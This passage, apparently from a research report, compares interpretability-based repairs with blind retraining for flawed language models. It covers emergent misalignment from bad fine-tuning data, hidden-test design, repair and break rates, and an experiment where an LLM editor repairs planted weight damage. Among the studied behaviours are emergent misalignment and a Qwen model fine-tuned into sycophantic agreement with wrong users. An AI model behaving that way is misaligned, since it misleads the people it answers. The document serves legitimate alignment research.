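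*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) offers some evidence from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the model's activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and removed them throughout fine-tuning on bad data. This reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Three attempts to edit the weights after fine-tuning left the tendency to misbehave in place. A mechanistic diagnosis can therefore identify directions that control a flaw without making it easy to repair a model that already has it.

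### Prompt length and the standard test

Even when two studies test the same flaw, their scores may not be comparable. Researchers disagree about whether interleaving harmless training data prevents emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) ranked a version of it among the best defences, but other work has been less favourable. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (ICML 2026) investigated the disagreement using Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and traced much of it to the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and lengthening the prompts substantially changed how much misalignment the test measured. No single property of the harmless data explained the disagreement.

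If one study reports a low score and another a high one, the difference may reflect the prompts more than the repairs. If a paper on steering uses short questions and a paper on retraining uses long ones, readers can't tell which repair is better by comparing the two percentages. The experimenter should test both repairs on the same prompts, at several lengths. If one repair does better on short prompts and the other on long ones, neither is better overall, and the experimenter should report both results.

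Prompt length can also confound tests with cues, since adding a coding instruction makes the prompt longer. But length can't easily explain one result in *Conditional misalignment*, where two questions differed by a single word. They asked the model to choose guests for either a "dinner party" or a "seafood dinner party", and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only to the seafood version. For longer cues, the experimenter should add a control prompt with the same length and a similar format but no connection to the flaw's origin.

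The choice of questions, the scoring and the length of answers also affect the result. The 20% rate that Betley and colleagues reported for GPT-4o came from the eight selected questions. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Domingues and colleagues add that the rate depends on which model judges the answers and on the threshold for calling one misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that apparent misalignment may partly reflect surface features of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to repair models almost immediately, and it recommends that future tests control for response length. Without that control, blind retraining might appear to work quickly when it has mainly changed the length of the answers.

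The ICML paper also uses internal information in a way that is close to a mechanistic repair. It identifies a region of the model's activations that predicts whether a set of harmless examples will prevent emergent misalignment. Rewriting harmless data to fall within that region substantially reduced the misalignment in both models. This method uses the network's internals to guide data selection. A full comparison would also need a sham arm, with data rewritten to fall in some other region.

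### A procedure for hidden tests

Neither repair team can write a fair final test, because each would tend to test what it had thought of fixing. The experimenter should give the job to a third party with no stake in the result.

1. **Give the test writer the planting record.** For a planted flaw, this includes the bad training data, its format and any trigger or system prompt. The repair teams and the diagnosticians must not see it, since a report that mentioned the cue would give one team part of the hidden test.
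2. **Write the tests before the repairs begin.** They should cover all five levels. About half of the prompts at the fourth level could use exact features of the planting data, and the rest could use paraphrases, opposites and prompts that share only a few words with it. The writer should also prepare control prompts of matching length.
3. **Try the tests on the flawed model and on a sound one.** A cue is useful if it brings out the flaw in the flawed model but not in the sound one. The writer should discard cues that make both misbehave, but keep some that affect neither, because a repair might make the model sensitive to something new.
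4. **Keep the tests and scores hidden.** Both teams can know that the final test will include unfamiliar contexts, but they shouldn't see any of the prompts or scores until they have submitted their final repairs.
5. **Give every repaired model the same further training.** One copy gets a fixed amount of harmless data. Another gets small, increasing amounts of the original bad data. If a sound model needs 1,000 bad examples to acquire the flaw and a repaired one needs only 100, the repair probably left much of the flaw in place.
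6. **Report each level separately.** Suppose that 10 of 100 prompts contain a cue. A repair that leaves the flaw in half of those 10 and nowhere else has an average failure rate of 5%, the same as a repair that fails on 5% of prompts of every kind. The two repairs would need very different follow-up work.

The test also has to be large enough to detect rare failures. If a model gives no bad answers in n independent attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n, so a model with no bad answers in 100 attempts could still fail 3% of the time. The scorer needs about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer from a model that fails 0.41% of the time. Answers to the same question tend to resemble one another, so Nadaf counts each question, not each answer, as the unit in statistical tests. For the same reason, writing more questions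 is better than collecting more answers to the same few.

Natural flaws, unlike planted ones, come with no record of how they were introduced. The test writer can ask the developer what kinds of data went into training and have several people independently guess where the flaw came from. But Dubiński and colleagues doubt that someone who doesn't know about the bad data would guess the right cues, and an exhaustive search may be impractical.

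A test writer could also use the model's activations to choose which prompts to try. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the activations that different prompts produce in inoculated models. Prompts whose activations were closer to those of the training context brought back more of the suppressed behaviour, and activation similarity predicted this effect better than text similarity alone. But tests chosen this way might favour or penalise a repair that acts on the same activations, so the scorer should report their results separately from those of tests that people wrote without looking inside the model.

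## Measuring what the repair breaks

A repair can pass every hidden test for the flaw and still make the model worse, because those tests don't check whether the repair spoiled answers that used to be good. To measure this damage, the scorer gives the original and repaired models the same large sample of requests and grades both sets of answers.

### Counting repaired and broken answers

An answer is repaired if it was wrong before and is right now, and broken if it was right before and is wrong now. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these positive and negative flips. *Arachne* (2019), which describes an early method for repairing image classifiers, turns the two counts into rates:

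repair rate = repaired answers / answers that were wrong before

break rate = broken answers / answers that were right before.

Repair and break rates are easy to misread because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose a model gives flawed answers to 100 of 10,000 requests. A fix with a 90% repair rate and a 1% break rate corrects 90 of those answers but breaks 99 of the other 9,900. The model now makes 100 − 90 + 99 = 109 mistakes, 9 more than before the fix.

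If a share f of requests shows the flaw, a repair reduces the number of mistakes only when

break rate < repair rate × f / (1 − f).

In the example, the break rate would have to be below 0.91%. If the flaw affected 20% of requests, the same fix could break up to 22.5% of the good answers before it did more harm than good. On a test set with 500 flawed and 500 sound requests, 450 repairs and 5 breakages would look very successful, even though the 1% break rate is above the example's limit. The experimenter therefore has to convert the rates into counts using the flaw's frequency in real use. The sample of sound requests also has to be large, because finding no breakages among 100 would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%, more than three times the limit.

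Average accuracy can't replace separate counts of the errors a repair fixes and the correct answers it breaks. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied successive releases of open language models and found that an update can raise average accuracy while breaking answers that the old version got right. *NeuRecover* (2022) compared repairs of image classifiers and found that retraining had a "shuffling effect", in which many improvements came with many new errors, sometimes within a single class of image. NeuRecover's own method, which uses the model's training history to limit new errors, fixed fewer errors than retraining but introduced few new ones. The medical triage study described later also reports both counts.

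Some apparent breakages happen by chance. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time will seem to break 5% of its correct answers on a second run. Sheng and Lu avoided this by making the models always choose the most probable next token. To test normal use, an experimenter can instead run the unrepaired model twice and compare the repair's break rate with the share of correct answers lost between those two runs.

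### When some errors matter more

Weighting errors by how much harm they do can change the verdict on the example. If each flawed answer misleads a customer about a price, with a weight of 5, and each broken answer is merely unhelpful, with a weight of 1, the fix is clearly worthwhile. But if just four of the 99 broken answers give a dangerous dose of medicine, with a weight of 100 each, the fix again does more harm than good.

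| Costs | Value of 90 repairs | Cost of 99 broken answers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every error costs 1 | 90 | 99 | −9 |
| Flawed answers cost 5, broken answers cost 1 | 450 | 99 | 351 |
| The same, but four broken answers cost 100 each | 450 | 95 + 400 = 495 | −45 |

*Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) makes the same point about medical applications, where missing an illness is generally worse than a false alarm. The experimenter should set the penalty for each kind of error before seeing any results, since almost any repair can score best under some set of penalties. Rare, severe errors can also make up most of the total penalty, and a random sample may contain none, so the scorer should search for them deliberately.

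### Other measures of damage

Marking thousands of answers is expensive, and many requests have no single right answer, so researchers use several other measures. Each misses some kinds of damage.

**Accuracy on unrelated tasks.** The scorer gives both models standard tests of subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the accuracy lost on such tests the drawdown. The drawdown can be zero even when the repair breaks some answers, if it corrects equally many others, and the tests may not cover the behaviour that the repair damaged. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) looks for such damage more systematically. It steers one behaviour at several strengths and builds a matrix of the resulting changes in every other behaviour on a list.

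**Loss on ordinary text.** This measures how well the model predicts the next token in text such as encyclopedia articles. For a passage of T tokens, it is

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise in the loss is a sign of general damage. But a model could start refusing reasonable requests without getting any worse at predicting an encyclopedia.

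**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.** This compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it needs no correct answers. If p is the original model's probability for token v at position t, and q is the repaired model's, then

KL = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v)).

The KL divergence is zero when the original and repaired models assign the same probabilities. If the original gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the repaired model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence at that position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The scorer should measure it on requests that the original model handled well, since a repair is supposed to change the flawed answers.

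KL divergence measures how far a model's outputs moved but not whether they got worse. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared two ways of shrinking Gemma-3-4B by setting some weights to zero. At the same divergence on a set of mathematics problems, and with nearly the same number of changed token choices, one method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio also found that, when the model and text were the same, KL reliably ranked compression methods by how many token choices they changed, but it did so much less reliably across different models and texts. Both arms of a repair experiment start from the same model, so the scorer can avoid this problem by using the same text for both. Felicio cautions that the results might not carry over to fine-tuning.

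Researchers also disagree about whether KL predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reported that KL on the new task reliably predicted how much a model forgot, whichever training method the researchers used. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate link on one dataset but often the opposite relationship on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link for one training method and none for another. A low KL is therefore not enough to show that a repair preserved the model's skills.

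To measure the coherence of long answers, a person or another language model rates whether each answer is grammatical, consistent and relevant. These ratings can catch failures that multiple-choice tests miss, such as a model that picks the right option but repeats itself endlessly when writing a paragraph. A high rating is weak evidence of accuracy, because a fluent answer can be false.

**Ability to learn afterwards.** The scorer trains the original and repaired models on the same new task, with the same data, and compares how quickly and how well they learn. The result depends on the choice of task, and a model that learns new tasks easily may also relearn the flaw easily. Preserving old skills can make learning harder. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA training damaged a 14-billion-parameter model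 so badly that it performed worse than an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Adding a penalty on KL divergence nearly eliminated the forgetting. A strong penalty made the model somewhat worse at the new task, but a weaker one still reduced forgetting substantially without this drawback. If the blind team left out this simple precaution, retraining would look more destructive than it needs to be.

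Some studies also measure the distance between the repaired and original weights, as the experiment with known weight damage does.

### Over-correction

A repair over-corrects when it also suppresses the behaviour in the cases that most resemble the flaw but where the behaviour was correct. For example, a model trained to rank 9.8 above 9.11 might then wrongly treat version 9.8 of a program as newer than version 9.11. General tests of knowledge and fluency would probably not detect this.

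A small 2026 experiment found severe over-correction in Qwen3-8B. The experimenters fine-tuned the model on examples in which users always proposed the right answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem and the model always praised it. When they then tested the model with users who proposed wrong answers, such as 61 for the numbers 1,260 and 1,140 (the right answer is 60), it agreed with them 52.23% of the time.

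The experimenters tried two remedies. In inoculation prompting, they used the training prompt to instruct the model to praise the user and agree whether or not the answer was correct. In reflection training, they started with the already sycophantic model, interrupted conversations to ask what should matter in the exchange, and trained the model only on its answers to that question. Inoculation prompting reduced agreement with wrong users to 5.19%, and reflection training reduced it to 1.78%.

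However, the model with reflection training also disputed the answer 54.3% of the time when the user was right. The inoculated model did so 14.7% of the time, close to the 13.2% of the model before any fine-tuning. Reflection training had reduced agreement with wrong users partly by making the model contrarian. If both kinds of error matter equally, and we set aside answers that gave no verdict, reflection training makes fewer errors than inoculation only when more than about 92% of users are wrong:

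(54.3 − 14.7) / [(54.3 − 14.7) + (5.19 − 1.78)] ≈ 0.92.

Reflection training did better when the experimenters tried to bring the flaw back. In a separate test, the instruction "Always agree with the user" raised agreement with wrong users from 11.9% to 97.4% in the inoculated model and from 0% to 37.4% in the reflection-trained model. Adding a sycophancy direction to the activations at layer 18 raised agreement from 0% to 46% in the inoculated model and from 0% to 4% in the reflection-trained one. A scorer who tested only for the flaw's return would have chosen the reflection-trained model, which disputes more than half of correct answers. The experiment used one model, one random seed and one artificial task. It also compared a method that prevents a flaw during training (inoculation) with one that repairs a model that already has it (reflection training).

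A model can agree less with wrong users without giving more correct answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculation on a rebuilt version of the divisor task, using 32 combinations of prompt and placement with four random seeds each. When sycophantic agreement fell substantially, the model mostly refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. In every condition, it rejected the false answer and supplied the right one less than 0.6% of the time. The scorer should therefore record both how often the flaw disappeared and what replaced it.

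Some over-correction is avoidable. *FIGS* (2026) tested system prompts on conversations where a model should sometimes resist the user and sometimes offer deserved validation. A strict factual prompt greatly reduced sycophancy, but the four models then failed to give due validation in 8.2% to 41.8% of cases. A more carefully worded prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to 24.9% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%, with at most two validation failures in 110 samples. The researchers tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

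To catch over-correction, whoever writes the hidden tests can pair each test of the flaw with a similar case that calls for the opposite response. In the sycophancy tests, half the users would be right. For the 9.11 error, the paired cases could include software versions, as well as decimals such as 9.85 and 9.8, where the number with more digits is bigger.

### Choosing a winner

One team may repair more answers but also break more. For example, starting from the same flawed model, the mechanistic team might repair 70 answers and break 10, while the blind team repairs 90 and breaks 40. The winner then depends on the rule for weighing repairs against breakages, which the experimenter should have published in advance.

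One option is to set a damage limit, disqualify any repair that exceeds it, and choose the remaining team that fixed the most answers. The mechanistic team wins with a limit of 20 broken answers, and the blind team wins with a limit of 50. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a similar rule for model updates, which holds the rate of broken answers at zero or below a set constant. A limit is simple and suits cases where some damage is unacceptable whatever the benefit. But it treats a repair just over the limit as worthless and ignores differences in damage below it.

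A limit of zero also makes the outcome depend heavily on the size of the test. Arachne, for example, counts a repair attempt as successful only if it fixes at least one input and breaks none. A repair that breaks one answer in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of breaking none in a test with 100 sound inputs, but only about a 5% chance with 3,000. It is better to set a small limit above zero and require the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below it.

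Another option is a trade-off curve. Each team submits its repair at several strengths, and the scorer plots repaired answers against broken ones. A steering team can vary α, and a retraining team can save the model at several stages of training. If one arm repairs more answers at every level of damage, it wins, and nobody has to decide how heavily to weigh a broken answer. A curve also prevents an arm from losing just because its team chose a poor setting. This method takes more testing, though, and if the curves cross, there is no overall winner.

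The experimenter can instead state an exchange rate, such as one repaired answer being worth two broken ones. The mechanistic team then scores 2 × 70 − 10 = 130 and the blind team scores 2 × 90 − 40 = 140. At a rate of one to one, the mechanistic team wins by 60 to 50. An exchange rate always produces a score and forces the experimenter to state a value judgement, but readers may reasonably disagree with the rate. If the paper also reports the rate at which the winner changes, here 1.5 broken answers per repaired one, readers can tell which team wins at the rate they prefer.

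The best plan for most repair experiments is to set a strict limit on severe errors and publish the curve for other errors. If the curves cross, an exchange rate fixed beforehand can decide the comparison.

### Does steering do more damage than prompting?

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) published the best-known early trade-off curves for interpretability methods in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to make four small language models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee or yoga, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, steering vectors, probes and the logit lens, which they adapted so that it could change activations as well as read them. For each method, they increased the intervention's strength and recorded how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. A language model rated coherence, and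 its ratings agreed well with people's.

Mechanistic interventions often harmed coherence, and all of them had a worse trade-off between success and coherence than prompting the model to talk about the topic. At high strength, they reduced the text to repetition, such as "Yoga" over and over. Among the interpretability methods, the logit lens and a variant of it did best on these simple topics, succeeding about 50% to 60% of the time with coherence close to normal. Prompting generally did better on more complex targets too, especially answering in French. Bhalla and colleagues judged only 30 tokens of each answer, so they could not measure damage that appears later in a long one.

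Results since then have been mixed. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, but steering matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits and misaligned behaviour. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes COAST, a method that accounts for which directions in the activations do more damage when disturbed, and reports a better balance between changing the target behaviour and preserving other skills.

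In the broadest comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, not including COAST, on two Gemma-2 models. The targets were up to 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers. They used eleven measures of side effects, covering areas such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and refusals. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average.

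That average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of those sets, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and damage. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

The study also included fine-tuning, which makes it more relevant to comparing mechanistic repair with blind retraining. The table shows some results for the smaller model on English prompts. Judges scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the figures show how those scores changed from the unmodified model's.

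| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| DiffMean (steering with a difference of averages) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR did better than full fine-tuning on all three measures, although the fine-tuning result covers only 13 concepts and the others cover 50. LoRA did far better than DiffMean, the simple direction-finding method described at the start. Whether steering beats retraining therefore depends on which version of each a team uses. Damage also tended to grow on unfamiliar inputs. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance than in English, so the scorer should measure damage on both familiar and new kinds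 of input.

These studies mostly added a topic or trait to a model's answers, whereas a repair removes an unwanted behaviour and may need a smaller intervention. Yang and colleagues' methods had to bring in concepts even when they were out of place, so some loss of relevance was almost inevitable.

*IRepair* (2025) provides some more favourable evidence from an actual repair. Its method finds the layers most sensitive to an error and concentrates training on them. In tests on reducing toxic output from models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion parameters, it was 43.6% more effective than DPO and disrupted general performance 46% less. As with the layer-restricted adapters discussed earlier, only a sham arm could show how much the choice of layers contributed.

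## An experiment with known damage to the weights

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, came close to running the whole comparison. They damaged the weights of five small language models and tried several ways to repair them. In one arm, another language model examined summaries of the damaged model's internals and chose an edit. Other arms used fixed rules, automatic searches or LoRA. They kept the original weights, so they could also measure how much of the damage each repair undid.

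The planted flaw resembles one that occurred naturally in a small Qwen model, which tended to reason in circles until it ran out of space. Earlier in November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had repaired the model by removing one direction from 64 columns of weights in each of two layers. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), this raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The demonstration did not show how much of the gain came from Astra's choices and how much came from a type of edit that a simple script could also have made.

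### The damage and the test questions

The five models had between 70 million and about 500 million parameters. SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 generate text one token at a time, while BERT and PubMedBERT fill in a missing word. Each prompt included four worked examples, followed by a question whose answer was an adjective from one of eight pairs of opposites, such as hot and cold. The question began with a distracting clause, such as "While fresh snow is white rather than hot", and then named the thing to describe. The same clause appeared before hot things and cold things, so a model that used only the clause could get at most half the answers right.

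Test A had 64 questions about things that had not appeared in training or tuning. Test B covered the same 64 things but used different sentence structures and added distracting clauses. For the three models that write text, an answer counted as correct only if the first word was right and the model did not then start repeating itself.

Bolla and colleagues damaged a table of weights that produces part of each layer's output. Each column of the table holds the pattern that the layer adds to its output when a particular internal number is active. They chose 64 columns in each of two layers, then added the same new pattern to some and subtracted it from the others. They designed the pattern to favour words of hesitation and suppress the adjectives that answered the questions. They repeated this with three random seeds, which selected different columns.

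On Test A, SmolLM2's accuracy fell from 75.00% to 2.08%, Pythia's from 70.31% to 0% and Qwen's from 76.56% to 0%. BERT's accuracy hardly changed on Test A but fell from 53.12% to 13.02% on Test B.

### How a projection repair works

Most of the arms used the same tool, a projection, which removes whatever part of a column lies along a chosen direction. It takes three steps:

1. Estimate the direction of the damage.
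2. Select the columns that seem to contain it.
3. Remove the part of each selected column that lies along that direction.

For a column w and a direction u of length 1, the last step is

w_repaired = w_damaged − α(u · w_damaged)u.

The product u · w_damaged measures how much of the column lies along u, and α sets the share to remove. For a whole table of weights, the same operation is

W_repaired = W_damaged − αUUᵀW_damagedM,

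where U contains one or more directions and M picks out the columns to change.

Only the oracle arm had the original weights, so nobody making a repair could look up the direction. The study offered two main recipes for estimating it. The position recipe runs the damaged model on eight sample prompts. For each layer, it compares the affected part's output at the point where the model has to answer to that part's average output over the preceding text. A large difference suggests that the layer is adding something unusual to the answer. The recipe then refines its estimate using the columns that point most strongly in that direction. The weight recipe needs no prompts. It takes unusually large columns and calculates which direction they have most in common.

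A projection usually removes too much. Suppose an original column is (1, 2) and the damage adds (3, 0), so the damaged column is (4, 2). An oracle repair subtracts (3, 0) and recovers (1, 2). A projection along (1, 0) with α = 1 removes all 4 units in that direction, including the 1 unit that was there before the damage, and leaves (0, 2). Setting α to 0.75 would restore this column exactly, but someone who sees only (4, 2) cannot tell that, and other columns would need other values of α.

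### The competing arms

The language model that chose repairs, which Bolla and colleagues call the editor, asked for summaries of the damaged model's outputs, weights and activations. It then stated a hypothesis and proposed the layers, recipe, columns and strength for an edit. A program did the arithmetic, applied the edit to a fresh copy of the damaged model, and reported the copy's accuracy and rate of repetition on 32 validation questions. The editor could test up to five edits before choosing one, and in the main experiment it always tested three.

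The other arms included:

- a fixed projection, which applied the position recipe to 64 columns in the two layers that looked most abnormal
- a scripted search, which tried up to five edits from a preset list and kept the best
- a black-box search, which tried five edits and used the earlier scores to decide what to try next
- a random search, which tried five random pairs of layers and strengths
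- LoRA, trained on 32 labelled examples for 25 steps, with a choice of four learning rates
- an oracle repair, which subtracted the damage exactly.

The name "black-box search" is misleading, because this arm used statistics about the weights and activations to decide which layers to consider. The fixed projection also used internal information. Both count as mechanistic repairs in this report, even though no person or language model interpreted the evidence. Of the arms that edited weights, random search was the closest to a method with no diagnosis. The experiment did not test a sham diagnosis or a behavioural one.

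### What the editor added

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Test A, averaged over the three seeds.

| Method | SmolLM2 | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, and oracle repair | 75.00 | 70.31 | 76.56 |
| Damaged model | 2.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 39.59 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Black-box search | 74.48 | 0 | 76.56 |
| Fixed projection | 74.48 | 66.15 | 54.17 |
| Scripted search | 74.48 | 66.15 | 75.52 |
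| Editor | 74.48 | 65.62 | 76.56 |

On SmolLM2, the editor tied with both black-box search and the fixed projection. On Pythia, the editor did far better than black-box search but got one fewer answer right, out of 192, than the fixed projection. The advantage over black-box search depended on the details of the damage. In a single run with 32 damaged columns in each layer of Pythia instead of 64, black-box search scored 68.75% and the fixed projection scored 6.25%.

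The editor's first proposal had the same average score as the fixed projection on all five models. Testing further edits helped substantially only with one seed on Qwen. In that run, the editor first tried the position recipe, which scored 12.50% on the validation questions and produced many repetitive answers. It then switched to the weight recipe on the same layers, which scored 78.12%. A mixture of the two recipes failed, so the editor chose the weight recipe. On Test A, this raised the number of correct answers from 6 to 49 out of 64.

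The editor's good decision didn't take much insight. A script scored 75.00% on Qwen and 66.15% on Pythia by trying three fixed edits, including both recipes, and keeping the best one. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an agent may find a successful edit by searching, without understanding the network. The Qwen session could be an example, since the editor tried three edits and kept the highest-scoring one.

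Most of the gain therefore came from the projection and the formulas for aiming it, which the researchers had supplied. Supplying a projection also gave every arm that used it a large hint, because a projection is well suited to damage that lies along one direction in a few columns, which is the kind Bolla and colleagues had planted.

On Pythia, the weight recipe selected the two damaged layers but still scored 0%, so it must have chosen the wrong direction or columns. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without planted damage. GPT-6 Astra searched three times for an edit that would improve a small Qwen model's mathematics. All three searches changed the same table of weights in layer 23, but the gains were 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. The most successful edit changed 1,023 numbers, and the least successful changed more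 than a million. A diagnosis that names only a layer, like those that Hase and colleagues tested, may leave out most of what a repair team needs to know.

### Restored behaviour and restored weights

A model can answer correctly again without having its old weights back. To measure the difference, Bolla and colleagues calculated

weight error = size of the remaining difference from the original weights / size of the damage,

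where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An exact repair has an error of 0, and the damaged model has an error of 1. In the two-number example, the projection leaves a difference of 1 unit from damage of 3 units, so its error is 0.33.

The editor's repairs had errors of about 0.07 on SmolLM2 and Pythia and 0.06 on Qwen, so they undid nearly all the damage. LoRA's errors were 1.01 on SmolLM2, 1.40 on Pythia and 1.18 on Qwen. LoRA left the damage in place and added weights that compensated for it, which moved the model further from the original even where its answers improved.

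The distinction matters because a test covers only some of a model's behaviour. On BERT, black-box search scored slightly higher than the editor on Test A (64.58% against 63.02%), but its weight error was 0.70, compared with the editor's 0.27. On Test B, which uses unfamiliar sentences, black-box search scored 34.90% and the editor 50.00%. The Test A scores alone would not have shown how much of the damage remained. But weight error doesn't always predict which repair will generalise better. On PubMedBERT, one of the fixed methods had a larger error than the editor (0.47 against 0.37) but scored higher on Test B (64.58% against 53.64%).

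The editor's repairs also changed less of the models' other behaviour. On 50 factual prompts, the KL divergence from the original SmolLM2 was 0.007 after the editor's repair and 2.226 after LoRA. SmolLM2's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, was 66.40 originally, 66.34 after the editor's repair and 184.29 after LoRA. Qwen showed the same pattern. But these comparisons leave out the damaged model, so it's unclear how much of the harm came from LoRA training and how much from planted damage that LoRA left in place.

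With a natural flaw, there are no original weights to return to, and several different edits may produce similar improvements. Kundu repeated the MIT experiment on the same Qwen model, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor. With the same number of model runs, the mathematics score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%, a gain of 51.4 percentage points, compared with 40.2 for Astra. But Claude changed the output stage and left alone the internal direction that Astra had removed. Its edits included making the model's choice of words more random and adjusting how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to between 20.9% and 22.1%. Astra's success therefore doesn't prove that the internal direction was the only cause of the looping, or the best place to intervene.

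### Repair followed by training

Repair and retraining can also work together. Bolla and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on top of some of the repaired models, so the final weights were W_repaired + BA. The table gives Test A accuracy after different amounts of training, always on the same 32 examples.

| Model and method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, LoRA alone | 86.98 | 96.88 | 96.35 |
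| SmolLM2, fixed projection then LoRA | 92.71 | 96.88 | 96.88 |
| SmolLM2, editor's repair then LoRA | 95.32 | 96.36 | 96.36 |
| Pythia, LoRA alone | 0 | 0 | 19.79 |
| Pythia, fixed projection then LoRA | 55.73 | 83.33 | 84.38 |
| Pythia, editor's repair then LoRA | 71.35 | 76.04 | 80.21 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA alone | 89.58 | 95.84 | 98.44 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed projection then LoRA | 100.00 | 99.48 | 99.48 |
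| Qwen2.5, editor's repair then LoRA | 100.00 | 98.96 | 99.48 |

On SmolLM2, repairing the model first gave a lead of about 8 points after 25 steps, but LoRA alone had caught up by step 50. Repairing first made a large and lasting difference on Pythia, where LoRA alone failed completely at first and had worked with only one of the three seeds after 100 steps. Starting from the editor's repair gave better results after 25 steps, but starting from the fixed projection was slightly ahead after 50 and 100.

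Many of these scores are higher than those of the undamaged models. SmolLM2 originally answered 75.00% of the questions correctly, so a score of 95.32% means that LoRA taught it to do the task better than it did before the damage. The gain was even larger for Pythia on Test B, where it scored 14.06% before the damage and 53.12% after the editor's repair and LoRA. A high score after training is therefore poor evidence of repair. Bolla and colleagues could have separated repair from additional learning by giving the undamaged models the same LoRA training and using the resulting scores as the reference, but they did not.

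The researchers may also have understated how well LoRA can work on Pythia. They chose its learning rate mainly by whether the first word of each answer was right, although the final test also rejected repetitive answers. In one Pythia run with LoRA after a fixed projection, the first word was right 81.25% of the time, but only 7 of the 64 answers were usable because most of the rest were repetitive. The editor, by contrast, received the repetition rate each time it tested an edit.

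Another arm used the diagnosis to guide retraining by restricting LoRA to the columns that seemed damaged, which filled the remaining cell of the two-by-two design described earlier. After 25 steps, this raised Pythia's score from 0% to 39.06% and Qwen's from 89.58% to 92.19%, but lowered SmolLM2's from 86.98% to 82.82% and BERT's from 97.40% to 82.81%. Knowing the damage's approximate location helped most when ordinary LoRA could not start learning, but elsewhere the restriction often prevented useful learning.

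### When the damage changes

Bolla and colleagues also planted wider damage in SmolLM2, using one seed for each kind. With 256 damaged columns in each layer, the model answered 10 of the 64 questions correctly after the editor's first proposal and 47 after its final choice. With four damaged layers, the scores were 12 and 49. Black-box search scored 0% and 29.7% in these two cases, but it could edit only two layers, a disadvantage when four were damaged. The scripted search, which could edit four, did about as well as the editor in both cases. With two other kinds of damage, the editor's final choice was slightly worse than its first.

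In a harder test, the researchers combined three kinds of damage. They altered an attention head, scaled up the weights in two layers and changed 64 columns in the same way as before. They gave the editor a tool for each kind. Average accuracy across the five models was 71.87% before the damage and 24.89% after it. Projecting only the columns raised accuracy to just 25.31%. With all three tools, the editor reached 71.25%, as did a script that scored the same three candidate repairs.

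The tie means that the editor chose among those candidates no better than a simple rule did. It is less clear how much skill it took to draw up the list, although the editor's first proposal alone scored 70.31%. The set of tools mattered, since the best combination of two tools reached only 64.38%. Each tool also matched one of the kinds of damage, so the researchers had again supplied part of the diagnosis.

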